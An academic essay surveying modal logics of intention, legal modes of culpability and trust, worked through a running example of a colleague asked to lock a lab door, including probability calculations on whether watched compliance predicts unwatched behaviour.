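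Broersen's own test of a voluntary act requires that the agent knows what he is bringing about and knows that it wasn't going to happen anyway. A weaker version of the second condition requires only that he doesn't think it was bound to happen. Someone thrown off a high building who is about to land on another person meets the first condition but fails the second, because he knows what he is about to do but can't prevent it. Ben with the caught sleeve fails the first, because he doesn't know that he is turning the key. The test handles both cases well, but to apply it the observer has to decide what knowledge to attribute to Ben.

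An axiom can affect grade 4 in the same way. Suppose the observer replaces weak realism with Cohen and Levesque's stronger condition, that *every* world that fits Ben's choices must also fit his beliefs. Meyer and colleagues call this strong realism. (Rao and Georgeff use the same name for something close to the converse.) Under this condition, if Ben believes he is about to turn the key and lock the door, he has chosen to lock it.

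| What the observer assumes | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Longin and Nguyen's axioms | robust | contingent |
| The same axioms without IntAct2 | contingent | contingent |
| Their axioms, and Ben believes the key won't lock the door | robust | refuted |
| Their axioms with strong realism, and Ben believes the key will lock the door | robust | robust |

The last row is a problem for proofs of grade 4, because it makes side effects count as compliance. Suppose Ben turns the key only to find out whether it is stiff, knowing that this will lock the door. With strong realism, the observer can still "prove" that he reached grade 4. With weak realism, Ben's grade 4 stays contingent, which seems right, since the observer can't tell from the trace whether he was testing the key or locking up.

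### What Ben works out, and how he thinks of the door

Logical omniscience can affect grade 5, which requires Ben to believe that Ann asked him. Suppose she leaves a note that says "Whoever used the centrifuge last, please lock up." Ben, who knows he used the centrifuge last, reads it.

In Longin and Nguyen's logic, the verdict that Ben believes she asked him is then robust, whether or not a real Ben would have worked it out. The logic in *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* lets an agent hold two beliefs without combining them, so the same verdict is contingent there. But its agents still believe everything that follows from any single belief, so the verdict is robust again if the observer writes the contents of the note and Ben's memory as one long belief. The observer cannot tell from the trace whether Ben has one belief here or two.

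The verdict can also depend on how the observer describes the door. Suppose the laboratory door is also the building's fire exit, but Ben doesn't know this. If he turns the key to lock the laboratory door, has he chosen to lock the fire exit?

Meyer and colleagues explain that in Bratman's theory, a desire or intention is directed at an action "under a certain description". The logic captures this if the observer uses two atoms, *lab* for "the lab door is locked" and *exit* for "the fire exit is locked". Both are true in the actual next world. But in one of the worlds that fit Ben's choices, the fire exit can be some other door, which he leaves unlocked. Then $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,lab$ is true and $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,exit$ is false. His first three grades are the same under both descriptions, but he reaches grade 4 only if the request was to lock the lab door.

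The fact that the two doors are the same has no effect on Ben's choices if the observer states it as a premise about the actual world. If the observer states it as an axiom, it holds in every world, including all those that fit Ben's beliefs and choices. It then follows that Ben chose to lock the fire exit, and the observer has, without any evidence, credited him with knowing the building's layout.

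If Ann said "lock the fire exit" and Ben didn't know which door that was, denying him grade 4 seems fair, because he did what she wanted only by luck. If locking a fire exit is forbidden, the same ignorance might count in his favour.

### Grading a violation

Criminal law has long graded acts by the state of mind behind them. In most legal systems, a crime requires both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Broersen lists five modes from American law, from the most to the least culpable:

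- **Purposefully:** the person's conscious aim is to act in this way.
- **Knowingly:** he is certain that his conduct will have the result.
- **Recklessly:** he is aware of the circumstances, but does what a law-abiding person would have refrained from doing.
- **Negligently:** he is unaware of the circumstances and consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware of them.
- **Strict liability:** his state of mind is irrelevant.

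Broersen writes these as different kinds of obligation in a version of stit logic where actions take effect at the next moment. $[\text{Ben xstit}]\,\varphi$ means that Ben's present choice guarantees that $\varphi$ will be true next, whatever anyone else does. $\mathsf{K}$ means "Ben knows that", and $V$ means that a violation has occurred. □ means "in every course of events that is still possible at this moment", not "always".

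Suppose Ben must keep the fire exit unlocked, and let *open* stand for "the fire exit is unlocked". Under strict liability, his obligation is

$$\Box\big(\neg[\text{Ben xstit}]\,open\to[\text{Ben xstit}]\,V\big).$$

Whatever he does, if he doesn't make sure that the exit stays unlocked, he brings about a violation. The other modes change only the condition to the left of the arrow:

| Mode | Ben commits a violation if … | Condition |
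|---|---|---|
| Knowingly | he knows he is making sure the exit gets locked | $\mathsf{K}[\text{Ben xstit}]\,\neg open$ |
| Knowingly recklessly | he knows he isn't making sure it stays unlocked | $\mathsf{K}\neg[\text{Ben xstit}]\,open$ |
| Strict liability | he isn't making sure it stays unlocked | $\neg[\text{Ben xstit}]\,open$ |
| Recklessly | he doesn't *know* that he is making sure it stays unlocked | $\neg\mathsf{K}[\text{Ben xstit}]\,open$ |

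The mode in the second row isn't on the legal list. Broersen found it by writing out the possible formulas and named it in a revised version of the paper, *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (2010). Negligence has no row because Broersen treats it as a form of strict liability, where what the person actually knew also makes no difference. "Purposefully" is missing too, because the logic has no operator for goals.

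In the first three rows of the next table, Ben turns the key and the fire exit locks, so an observer at the door sees the same thing each time. In the last row, the lock is jammed and the exit stays unlocked.

| Ben turns the key, and … | Knowingly | Knowingly recklessly | Strict liability | Recklessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he knows that this is the fire exit and that the lock works | violation | violation | violation | violation |
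| he knows that this is the fire exit and that the worn bolt catches only sometimes | none | violation | violation | violation |
| for all he knows, the fire exit is another door that nobody can lock just now | none | none | violation | violation |
| the lock is jammed, but he doesn't know it | none | none | none | violation |

The verdict on the same turn of the key depends on what Ben knew, just as the grade of compliance does. In Broersen's informal account of the legal modes, strict liability allows the fewest excuses, but the formula for recklessness is stricter than the one for strict liability. Knowledge has to be true, so anyone who isn't making sure that the exit stays unlocked can't know that he is making sure of it. Every violation under strict liability is therefore also a violation under "recklessly", even if Ben had no idea that the door was the fire exit. Broersen notes that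 an obligation to do something knowingly implies an obligation to do it, but doesn't mention that this conflicts with his informal ranking.

"Knowingly recklessly" is closer to the legal meaning of recklessness. Under it, Ben is at fault if he takes a chance on a worn bolt, but not if he doesn't know which door he is locking. It also matches Broersen's description of recklessness as knowingly risking an unlawful outcome.

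Not knowing that this is the fire exit differs from not knowing that locking fire exits is against the rules. In all the formulas above, ignorance of the rules is no excuse, because Ben needn't know that he is bringing about a violation. To allow this excuse, Broersen replaces $[\text{Ben xstit}]\,V$ with $\mathsf{K}[\text{Ben xstit}]\,V$, so that the obligation applies only if Ben would *know* he was committing a violation. Unlike breaking a law, reaching grade 5 for a request requires the agent to have heard of the request.

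Later work adds the missing attitude. Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) separates what an agent's choice does, what the agent knows or believes it does, and what the agent intends by it. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines operators for knowledge, belief, obligation and intention to describe several modes of responsibility.

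Using the notion of an *attempt* in place of purpose can give the wrong result. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*, defines an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success, where the probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about what others are choosing at the same moment. Suppose Ben is nearly certain that Cara is holding the bolt back from the other side, and turns the key only to be seen trying. Turning it still gives the door its best chance of getting locked, so by this definition he attempts to lock it, even though locking it was not his purpose.

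### Should the observer claim only robust verdicts?

A cautious observer might give only robust verdicts. Such an observer would never be wrong about Ben because of a bad guess about his mind. More evidence couldn't overturn a robust verdict either, because it can only rule out some of the attributions that fit, and a verdict that is true under all of them is true under those that remain (unless none remain, in which case one of the assumptions was false).

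But a verdict is robust only relative to the assumptions. For an observer who uses IntAct2, the verdict that Ben chose to turn the key is robust, but it is wrong if his sleeve turned the key. An observer could make any verdict consistent with the trace robust by adding it to the assumptions. So the policy protects Ben only if the observer is as careful about axioms as about guesses.

This policy would also leave the observer with very little to say. Nothing above grade 3 is robust on this trace, so the observer could never conclude that Ben meant to lock the door, even if he had said so, checked the handle afterwards and told Ann by message that it was done. A court that followed the same policy could convict people only of strict liability offences, because a guilty mind is never visible in the act. Courts do convict people of acting knowingly, and it would be odd to hold that they never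 have good enough reason to.

The policy also gives equal weight to every attribution that fits. The attribution that Ben hates locked doors and always picks his worst option counts as much as the attribution that he wants the door locked. Models that assign probabilities to attributions can treat the first as unlikely, but then the verdict is only probable, and it depends on the observer's prior probability for each attribution.

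A better policy is to include the uncertain assumptions in the verdict. The observer can't prove that Ben reached grade 4, but can prove that he did if he believed that Ann had asked and chooses to lock the door whenever he believes that. This conditional is robust, and anyone who disagrees about Ben knows which assumptions to question.

Some conditionals of this kind are worthless because they assume what they conclude. "If Ben chose to lock the door, he chose to lock it" is true whatever attitudes we attribute to Ben, so it is robust but uninformative. The assumptions are useful only if someone could test them separately, for example by finding out whether Ben was wearing headphones when Ann spoke, or whether he still turns the key when nobody is watching.

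## What a proof of compliance supports about trust

Suppose the observer has proved that Ben complied last night with Ann's request to lock the door, and has listed every assumption behind the proof. Tonight Ann wants the door locked again, and she can either ask Ben or walk back and lock it herself. Her decision depends on what Ben will do tonight, which the proof does not cover.

### What it means to trust Ben with the door

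Some writers treat trust as a probability. For Diego Gambetta, Ann's trust in Ben is the probability she gives to his doing the job. Castelfranchi and Falcone define trust by what Ann wants and what she believes about Ben. Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, explains their theory and compares three logics for it. At its core, Ann trusts Ben to turn the key if she has the goal that the door be locked and believes three things:

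- Ben is able to turn the key.
- Turning it will lock the door.
- He is going to turn it, which for a person means that he intends to.

Without the goal, Ann would only be making a forecast, but she needn't have thought about the goal. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's example, one person trusts another to pay her taxes without thinking about it, and his goal becomes apparent only when he is upset to learn that she hasn't paid.

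Herzig, Lorini, Hübner and Vercouter turned this definition into a formula. Their logic shares the axioms for belief, choice and action that the observer has been using. Let *able* stand for $\neg\mathsf{After}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\bot$, *works* for $\mathsf{After}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ and *intends* for $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$, and let $\mathsf{F}$ mean "at some later moment". Ann trusts Ben with the door when

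$$\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ann}}\,\mathsf{F}\,locked\ \wedge\ \mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}(able\wedge works\wedge intends).$$

It follows that she expects him to lock it. The derivation repeats, inside Ann's beliefs, the earlier argument from Ben's choice to his action:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}(able\wedge works\wedge intends)$ | definition of trust |
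| 2 | $(able\wedge intends)\to\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$ | axiom IntAct1 |
| 3 | $(\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top\wedge works)\to\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ | theorem |
| 4 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}\big((able\wedge works\wedge intends)\to\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked\big)$ | lines 2 and 3, necessitation |
| 5 | $\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\,locked$ | lines 1 and 4, axiom K |

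Line 5 is about Ann's beliefs, which can be false. Let $w$ be the actual world, where Ben is about to go home. Let $v$ be the only world that fits Ann's beliefs, where he is about to turn the key and the lock works. At $w$ Ann trusts Ben, but the door stays open. She would also be wrong if he had lost the key, or if he turned it and the bolt slipped. But she can't be wrong about whether she trusts him, because in this logic she trusts him exactly when she believes she does.

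The definition requires Ann to believe only one thing about Ben's state of mind, that he intends to turn the key, which is only grade 3. She can therefore trust Ben even if he just wants people to see him trying, as long as she will be there to watch, and her expectation will be correct.

Ann can fail to trust Ben in several ways. She *distrusts* him if she believes that at least one of the three conditions is false, and *mistrusts* him if she believes he is able and willing to bring about the opposite of what she wants. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that she *lacks* trust if she has no view. Nygren writes lack of trust as a goal without the belief on line 1. But that formula is also true of someone who distrusts Ben, so it needs a further clause to rule out the belief that at least one condition is false.

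### Three treatments of time

The definition covers only what Ben is about to do. Herzig and colleagues restricted it this way because, if trust required Ann to believe only that Ben would eventually turn the key, she could trust him even if he put it off forever.

In Herzig and colleagues' logic, Ann has to want the door locked at some later moment, whereas in a logic by Demolombe and Lorini she has to want it locked at the very next one. This difference affects whether trust in two separate results implies trust in both together. Suppose a woman trusts a lender to provide her with money and, by the same loan, to secure her daughter's education. In Demolombe and Lorini's logic, it follows that she trusts the lender to bring about both at the same time. In Herzig and colleagues' logic this doesn't follow, which seems right, because the money will be gone by the time her daughter is educated.

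The logic by Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen adds the condition that it is publicly established between Ann and Ben that he is about to act. It also defines ability oddly. Ben is able to turn the key only when he is about to turn it, so Ann couldn't believe that he is able but unwilling. This is because "after Ben turns the key, $\varphi$" means "if he is about to turn it, then $\varphi$ is true next". If he isn't about to turn it, the "if" part is false, so every such statement is true, including the one that marks him as unable.

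Nygren also applied the first two logics to trust in the users of an Internet forum and concluded that a formal account of trust has to model time accurately, especially how time and goals interact.

### From last night to tonight

The observer's proof doesn't give Ann any of the three beliefs she needs. Ben was able to turn the key last night, but he may have lost it since, and the bolt that caught last night may slip tonight.

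Ben's intention is the hardest to carry over. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he gives up the goal of locking the door once he believes he has locked it, so the intention the observer proved ended when he complied. Instead, whatever produced that intention, such as a rule of adopting Ann's requests, has to last until tonight.

Herzig and colleagues have a definition that can supply this missing premise. Ann has *dispositional trust* in Ben under circumstances $k$ if she thinks she may at some point want the door locked in those circumstances, and

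$$\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}\,\Box\big((k\wedge\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ann}}\,\mathsf{F}\,locked)\to(able\wedge works\wedge intends)\big).$$

They prove that if Ann has this trust, wants the door locked and believes that $k$ holds, then she trusts Ben in the original sense. Ann is right about her own goals, so she believes that she wants the door locked. She also believes $k$, and □ covers the present moment, so the three conditions follow by axiom K.

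The □ is the persistence premise, and it is very strong. If Ben is at home with flu on even one evening next year when Ann asks, her belief is false. She could add "and Ben is well" to $k$, but then she has to find out whether he is well before relying on him. She also has to choose a $k$ that holds only briefly. If $k$ is "Ann has asked", and that stays true all evening while she still wants the door locked, the formula requires Ben to be turning the key at every moment. Something like "Ann has asked, and it is now time to lock up" works better.

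Even if nothing about Ben changes overnight, Ann has to know which circumstances trigger his behaviour. The four attributions that fitted last night's trace give different answers:

| Attribution | Ben turns the key when … | If Ann asks him to lock up at four and nobody is watching, he … |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Ann has asked | locks the door |
| Pretending | Ann has asked and someone is watching | leaves it |
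| Unaware | he is leaving the equipment unattended | locks it only if he is leaving |
| Habit | it is six o'clock | leaves it until six |

Grade 3 was robust across all four, but it doesn't support any prediction about four o'clock. A proof of grade 5 supports the prediction only if the observer had independent evidence for the proof's premises and Ben still adopts Ann's requests.

### What a track record adds

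Ann could instead base her trust on how often Ben has locked up when asked. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, distinguish this *experience-based* trust from *cognitive* trust, which also depends on the other agent's mental state. The two can easily differ. If Ben has a perfect record but Ann has just found his key on her desk, she shouldn't expect him to lock the door tonight. If Cara has never locked up before but has the key and has promised to do it, Ann may have good reason to rely on her.

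Even a long record can also leave out relevant evidence. Suppose Ann considers two attributions equally likely. Under A, Ben wants the door locked. Under B, he wants people to see him trying to lock it. Both give the same probability that he turns the key when watched. When he thinks he is alone, he turns it with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The lock always works.

Each watched success multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same number, so a hundred of them leave the odds exactly even. One unwatched success changes them a great deal:

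$$P(A\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

The probability of another unwatched success is then $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

| What Ann has seen | Probability of A | Probability that Ben locks up next time he is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 watched successes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, then one unwatched success | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The same, then two unwatched successes | 0.99 | 0.89 |
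| The same, then one unwatched failure | 0.10 | 0.18 |

After the hundred watched successes, Ben's record is perfect, and someone who went by the record alone would expect him to lock up tonight. Ann should regard it as a coin toss if nobody will be there. (Under B, Ben began by thinking that the lock was jammed, and a hundred locked doors would presumably have changed his mind. But this makes no difference to the numbers, because he still cares only about being seen.)

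The 0.82 probability that Ben locks up alone assumes that his attitudes persist. If there is a one in ten chance that he has switched overnight, from A to B or from B to A, the probability of A drops to 0.82 and the probability that he locks up alone drops to about 0.76. If the chance of a switch is one half, both fall back to 0.5, and the successful trial is useless for predicting whether he will lock up alone.

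### Computing trust in a model

Huang and colleagues present a logic, PRTL\*, in which one can calculate trust for a whole system of agents. The model lists the system's states and the probability that each combination of actions leads from one state to another. The model also has steps in which an agent only takes on a new goal or intention. An intention is a plan for choosing actions. Ann can't distinguish histories in which she would have observed the same things, so her belief $be$ is a probability distribution over those histories, conditional on what she has observed.

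The logic has separate operators for trust in what Ben can do and trust in what he is willing to do. In the simpler case where each agent's mental state fixes how it acts, Ann has *competence trust* of at least $q$ that Ben will bring about $\psi$ if

$$\sum_{\rho} be(\rho)\cdot\max_{x\,\in\,\text{legal}(\rho)}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,x)\ \ge\ q,$$

and *disposition trust* of at least $q$ if

$$\sum_{\rho} be(\rho)\cdot\min_{x\,\in\,\text{possible}(\rho)}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,x)\ \ge\ q.$$

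Here $\rho$ is a history and $x$ an intention. The legal intentions are those open to Ben, and the possible ones are those he has some chance of adopting. Competence trust therefore assumes the best of his legal intentions, and disposition trust assumes the worst of his possible ones.

The worked example is a game in which Alice has \$10 and Bob has \$5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the \$15 into \$40. He can then share it, leaving each with \$20, or keep it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an "investor" or an "opportunist". An opportunist always keeps the money. An investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is "active", the type who usually invests. Her investment raises Bob's confidence that she is active from 2/3 to 6/7, which is above 70%, so he shares the money if he is an investor.

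| After Alice invests | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence trust that Bob will share | 1 | Either type of Bob could decide to share |
| Disposition trust that he will share | 1/2 | The investor shares and the opportunist doesn't |
| Alice's belief that he will share | 3/8 | She gives an investor only a 3/4 chance of sharing |

Strangely, Alice trusts Bob more than she believes in him, because disposition trust uses the intentions Bob might really adopt, which she can't see, while her belief uses her own inaccurate idea of how investors behave. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest an alternative definition based on Alice's expectations. In this example, that definition would also give 3/8, which seems a better measure of her trust.

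Disposition trust is also very sensitive to small doubts, because it takes the minimum over Ben's possible intentions regardless of how likely each one is. If Ben has a 99% chance of deciding to turn the key and a 1% chance of deciding not to, Ann's disposition trust is 0. With attributions A and B, the result depends on what 0.9 and 0.1 measure. If they measure how reliably Ben carries out a single fixed intention, her disposition trust after the unwatched success is 0.82, as before. If they measure how likely he is to decide to turn the key, her disposition trust is 0, since he might decide against it under either attribution. Huang and colleagues advise building models in which agents have few possible intentions at each point.

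PRTL\* also has a built-in persistence premise for trust formulas about the future, which is that nobody changes their goals or intentions after the one change by Ben that the formula covers. So a value for "Ben will lock the door at some point this month" leaves out the possibility that he changes his mind next week.

No algorithm can check every PRTL\* formula on every model, even if the formulas concern only one agent's beliefs. Some restricted versions can be checked:

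| Version | What it allows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL\* | Claims about a limited number of steps, including some beliefs about beliefs | at most exponential time, and PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL\*₁ | Claims about the long run, but only about one agent's trust, without nesting and with restrictions on the system | PSPACE-complete |
| PQRTL\*₁ | Claims that someone will come to trust completely in something already true | polynomial time |

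The fast version requires that the condition stay true once it is true. It could handle "if Ben is honest, Ann will almost certainly end up trusting him completely", provided Ben never stops being honest, but it can't express a trust level of 0.82.

A shorter paper with the same title, by Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), uses disposition trust to define *overtrust*. If an agency rates Bob at $q$ based on his investment record, one can check whether Alice's trust in him exceeds $q$. Ben's rating would have to come from the right sort of record, because a rating based on a hundred evenings when he was watched would wrongly suggest that Ann does not overtrust him when he is alone.

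### Deciding whether to rely on Ben

Ann can trust Ben to lock the door without asking him to do it. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, she moves from trust to *reliance* when she decides to have him lock it instead of doing it herself, and then to *delegation* when she hands him the job. She may also have to delegate to him without trusting him, for example if she is away and only Ben is in the building.

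They also give a rule for when to delegate. With $p$ for the probability of success and $U$ for the value of each outcome, Ann should ask Ben if

$$p_{\text{Ben}}\,U(\text{Ben succeeds})+(1-p_{\text{Ben}})\,U(\text{Ben fails})$$

is greater than the same sum for doing it herself. Suppose a locked door is worth 10 to her and walking back costs 3. If she is almost certain to manage it herself, that option is worth about 7. Asking Ben, who will be alone, is worth $10\times0.5=5$ after the hundred watched successes and 8.2 after one unwatched success. So a single unwatched trial changes her decision, and the hundred watched evenings don't.

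Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the probability of success by multiplying the strengths of Ann's beliefs that Ben can do it, that he will do it and that it will work. If she is 90% sure of each, her trust is about 73%. Multiplying is right only if the three are independent, or if each figure already takes the others into account. For example, a broken lock makes success less likely, and if Ben knows about it, he is also less likely to try.

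In 2026, Costantini and Pitoni, in *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, made trust decide what an agent is allowed to do. L-DINF is a logic of agents that reason, act and cooperate in groups. Their extension gives each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high. For each action, a separate authority sets two thresholds for the decision:

| The agent's trust level | Decision |
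|---|---|
| At or above the autonomy threshold | It may act alone |
| Between the two thresholds | It must delegate |
| At or below the blocking threshold | Nobody acts on its decision |

In one example, hackers may have broken into a computer. A junior analyst with medium trust is able to cut the machine off from the network. That trust level is above the low blocking threshold but below the very high autonomy threshold for this action, so the analyst has to delegate. A senior responder with very high trust takes over and chooses to restrict the machine's network access instead, because that is less disruptive. If the authority raised the blocking threshold to medium, the policy would block the junior analyst altogether.

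The approach separates how much someone trusts an agent from how much trust an action requires, so people can argue about each on its own. But the trust levels come from outside the logic, which doesn't determine whether 0.82 is "high" or whether a perfect record of observed successes should count at all.

It also defines intention in a way that the observer can't use. An agent intends an action exactly when it can physically perform it and its trust level is high enough. If Ann's evaluator lowered Ben's rating below the required level while he was turning the key, then by this definition he would stop intending to turn it, whatever his state of mind. And if trust in Ben depends on what he intends, as it does for Castelfranchi and Falcone, the two definitions are circular. "Is authorised to intend" would be a better name for what the formula describes. Costantini and Pitoni prove completeness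 only for the part of the logic that their extension leaves unchanged.

### Knowing whom and what to trust

Suppose Ben is a program and somebody has proved that he locks the door whenever Ann asks. In the logics above, Ann automatically believes every theorem. In practice, she may never have heard of the proof or not understand it. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) compares a proof to evidence in court, which can persuade people only if it is available and they can follow it.

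Trust in a program also depends on how it is presented. Genco's example is a person who trusts software from the official website but not a pirated copy with the same code. Ann might likewise trust "the lock controller we tested" but not "the program on this memory stick", even though they are the same program.

Genco's logic allows an agent to trust a program under one description but not another, even when the two descriptions provably refer to the same thing. Trusting a program with a task requires knowing that there is a justification for the claim that it will do the task. In many logics, anything provable automatically has a justification, so a justification for one copy would carry over to the other. Genco drops that rule. This seems to describe how people behave, and sometimes how they should. Ann, for example, can't see the code on the memory stick, and the pirated copy could have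 been different.

Anyone who relies on a proof of compliance must also trust the records behind it. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Two minutes later the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.95%, a loss of \$136.5 billion, and one trader blamed automatic trading programs that monitor the news. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses the case to distinguish data that people *trust* from *trustworthy* data, which reflects the facts. In its notation, $\mathsf{B}_X^T\varphi$ means that someone who trusts the data $T$ and has access to the data $X$ believes $\varphi$. This is true if $\varphi$ holds in every world where $T$ is trustworthy and where $X$ and any data already announced have the same values as in the actual world.

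Here is the same situation with a text message from Ben:

| World | Door | Ben's message | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | unlocked | "Not locked yet" | yes |
| $w_2$ (actual) | unlocked | "Locked" | no |
| $w_3$ | locked | "Locked" | yes |

Once Ann has read the message, only $w_2$ and $w_3$ are left. If she trusts it, she considers only $w_3$ and believes that the door is locked. She can't discover her mistake by reflecting on her trust, because under the axiom $\mathsf{B}_X^T(\mathsf{B}_Y^T\varphi\to\varphi)$, someone who trusts the data believes that whatever it leads people to believe is true.

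She could discover it from a camera that shows the door open. If she also trusts the camera, there is no world in which both it and the message are trustworthy, so by the definition she believes everything, including contradictions. She has to stop trusting one of them, and Jiang and colleagues leave open how she should choose. The observer is in the same position, since every line of a proof marked "seen in the trace" depends on trusting the trace. Model checking for this logic takes only polynomial time, so the consequences of that trust are easy to compute.

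When Ben has delegated the job, Ann may hear about the door only through a chain of people. Voorneveld and Laud (2026), in *Modal Logic for Distributed Trust*, define trust in someone's word by a conditional. With $\mathsf{I}_{\text{Ann}\leftarrow\text{Ben}}\,\varphi$ for "Ben has told Ann that $\varphi$", she trusts him about the door if

$$\mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ann}}(\mathsf{I}_{\text{Ann}\leftarrow\text{Ben}}\,locked\to locked).$$

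This can be true before Ben has told her anything. Suppose Dan locks the door and tells Cara, she tells Ben what Dan said, and Ben passes it all on to Ann. Ann can conclude that the door is locked if three things hold:

1. Cara vouches for Dan's word about the door, and Ben passes this on. It follows from what Ben has told Ann that, according to Cara, the door is locked.
2. Ben vouches for Cara's word. It then follows from what he has told Ann that the door is locked.
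3. Ann trusts Ben's word, so she believes it.

The weakness is that Ann now accepts "the door is locked" from Ben even if he made it up and never heard from Dan. Voorneveld and Laud suggest trusting the people in the middle only about what others have told them, requiring several sources, or letting everyone check with a shared authority. This problem occurs on the Internet, where certificate authorities vouch for who owns which encryption key and can also vouch for other authorities. Several times, one of them has vouched for an organisation that shouldn't have been a certificate authority.

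The logic is decidable, and its proofs show which assumptions each conclusion depends on. If the door turns out to be open, Ann can work out whose statement was wrong. But trusting what Ben says is different from trusting him to act. If he truthfully reports every evening that he forgot to lock up, Ann should believe his reports but ask someone else to lock the door.

### Whether trust needs attitudes at all

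An engineer might object that none of this requires beliefs or intentions. If Ben is a program and a model checker has shown that he turns the key after every request, whether or not anyone is watching, then Ann can rely on him without any view about his mind. It no longer matters whether A or B describes him better, because he behaves the same either way.

Castelfranchi and Falcone would accept much of this. At the basic level, they see no difference in principle between trusting an agent and trusting an object, as when people trust an alarm clock to wake them or a chair to hold them up.

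Herzig and colleagues' logic supports the objection even more directly. IntAct1, IntAct2 and the axiom linking Do to After together imply that Ben is about to turn the key if and only if he is able to and intends to. We can therefore replace *able* and *intends* in the definition of trust with $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$, which mentions no attitude of Ben's. For tonight's turn of the key, Ann's trust in Ben then consists of a goal of hers and a prediction about what he will do.

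Ben's attitudes matter to how Ann predicts what he will do. When Ben is a person, she has only a finite record of what he did in particular circumstances. The hundred watched successes don't show what he does when nobody is looking. To predict how he will handle a request at four o'clock, or what he will do on an evening when he is alone, she needs some idea of what he was trying to do in the cases she knows about.

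So the objection is right when somebody has proved how Ben behaves in every situation Ann cares about. Even then, she needs a version of the persistence premise: the program Ben runs tonight has to be the one in the proof, and Ben's sensors and motors have to work as assumed in the proof.
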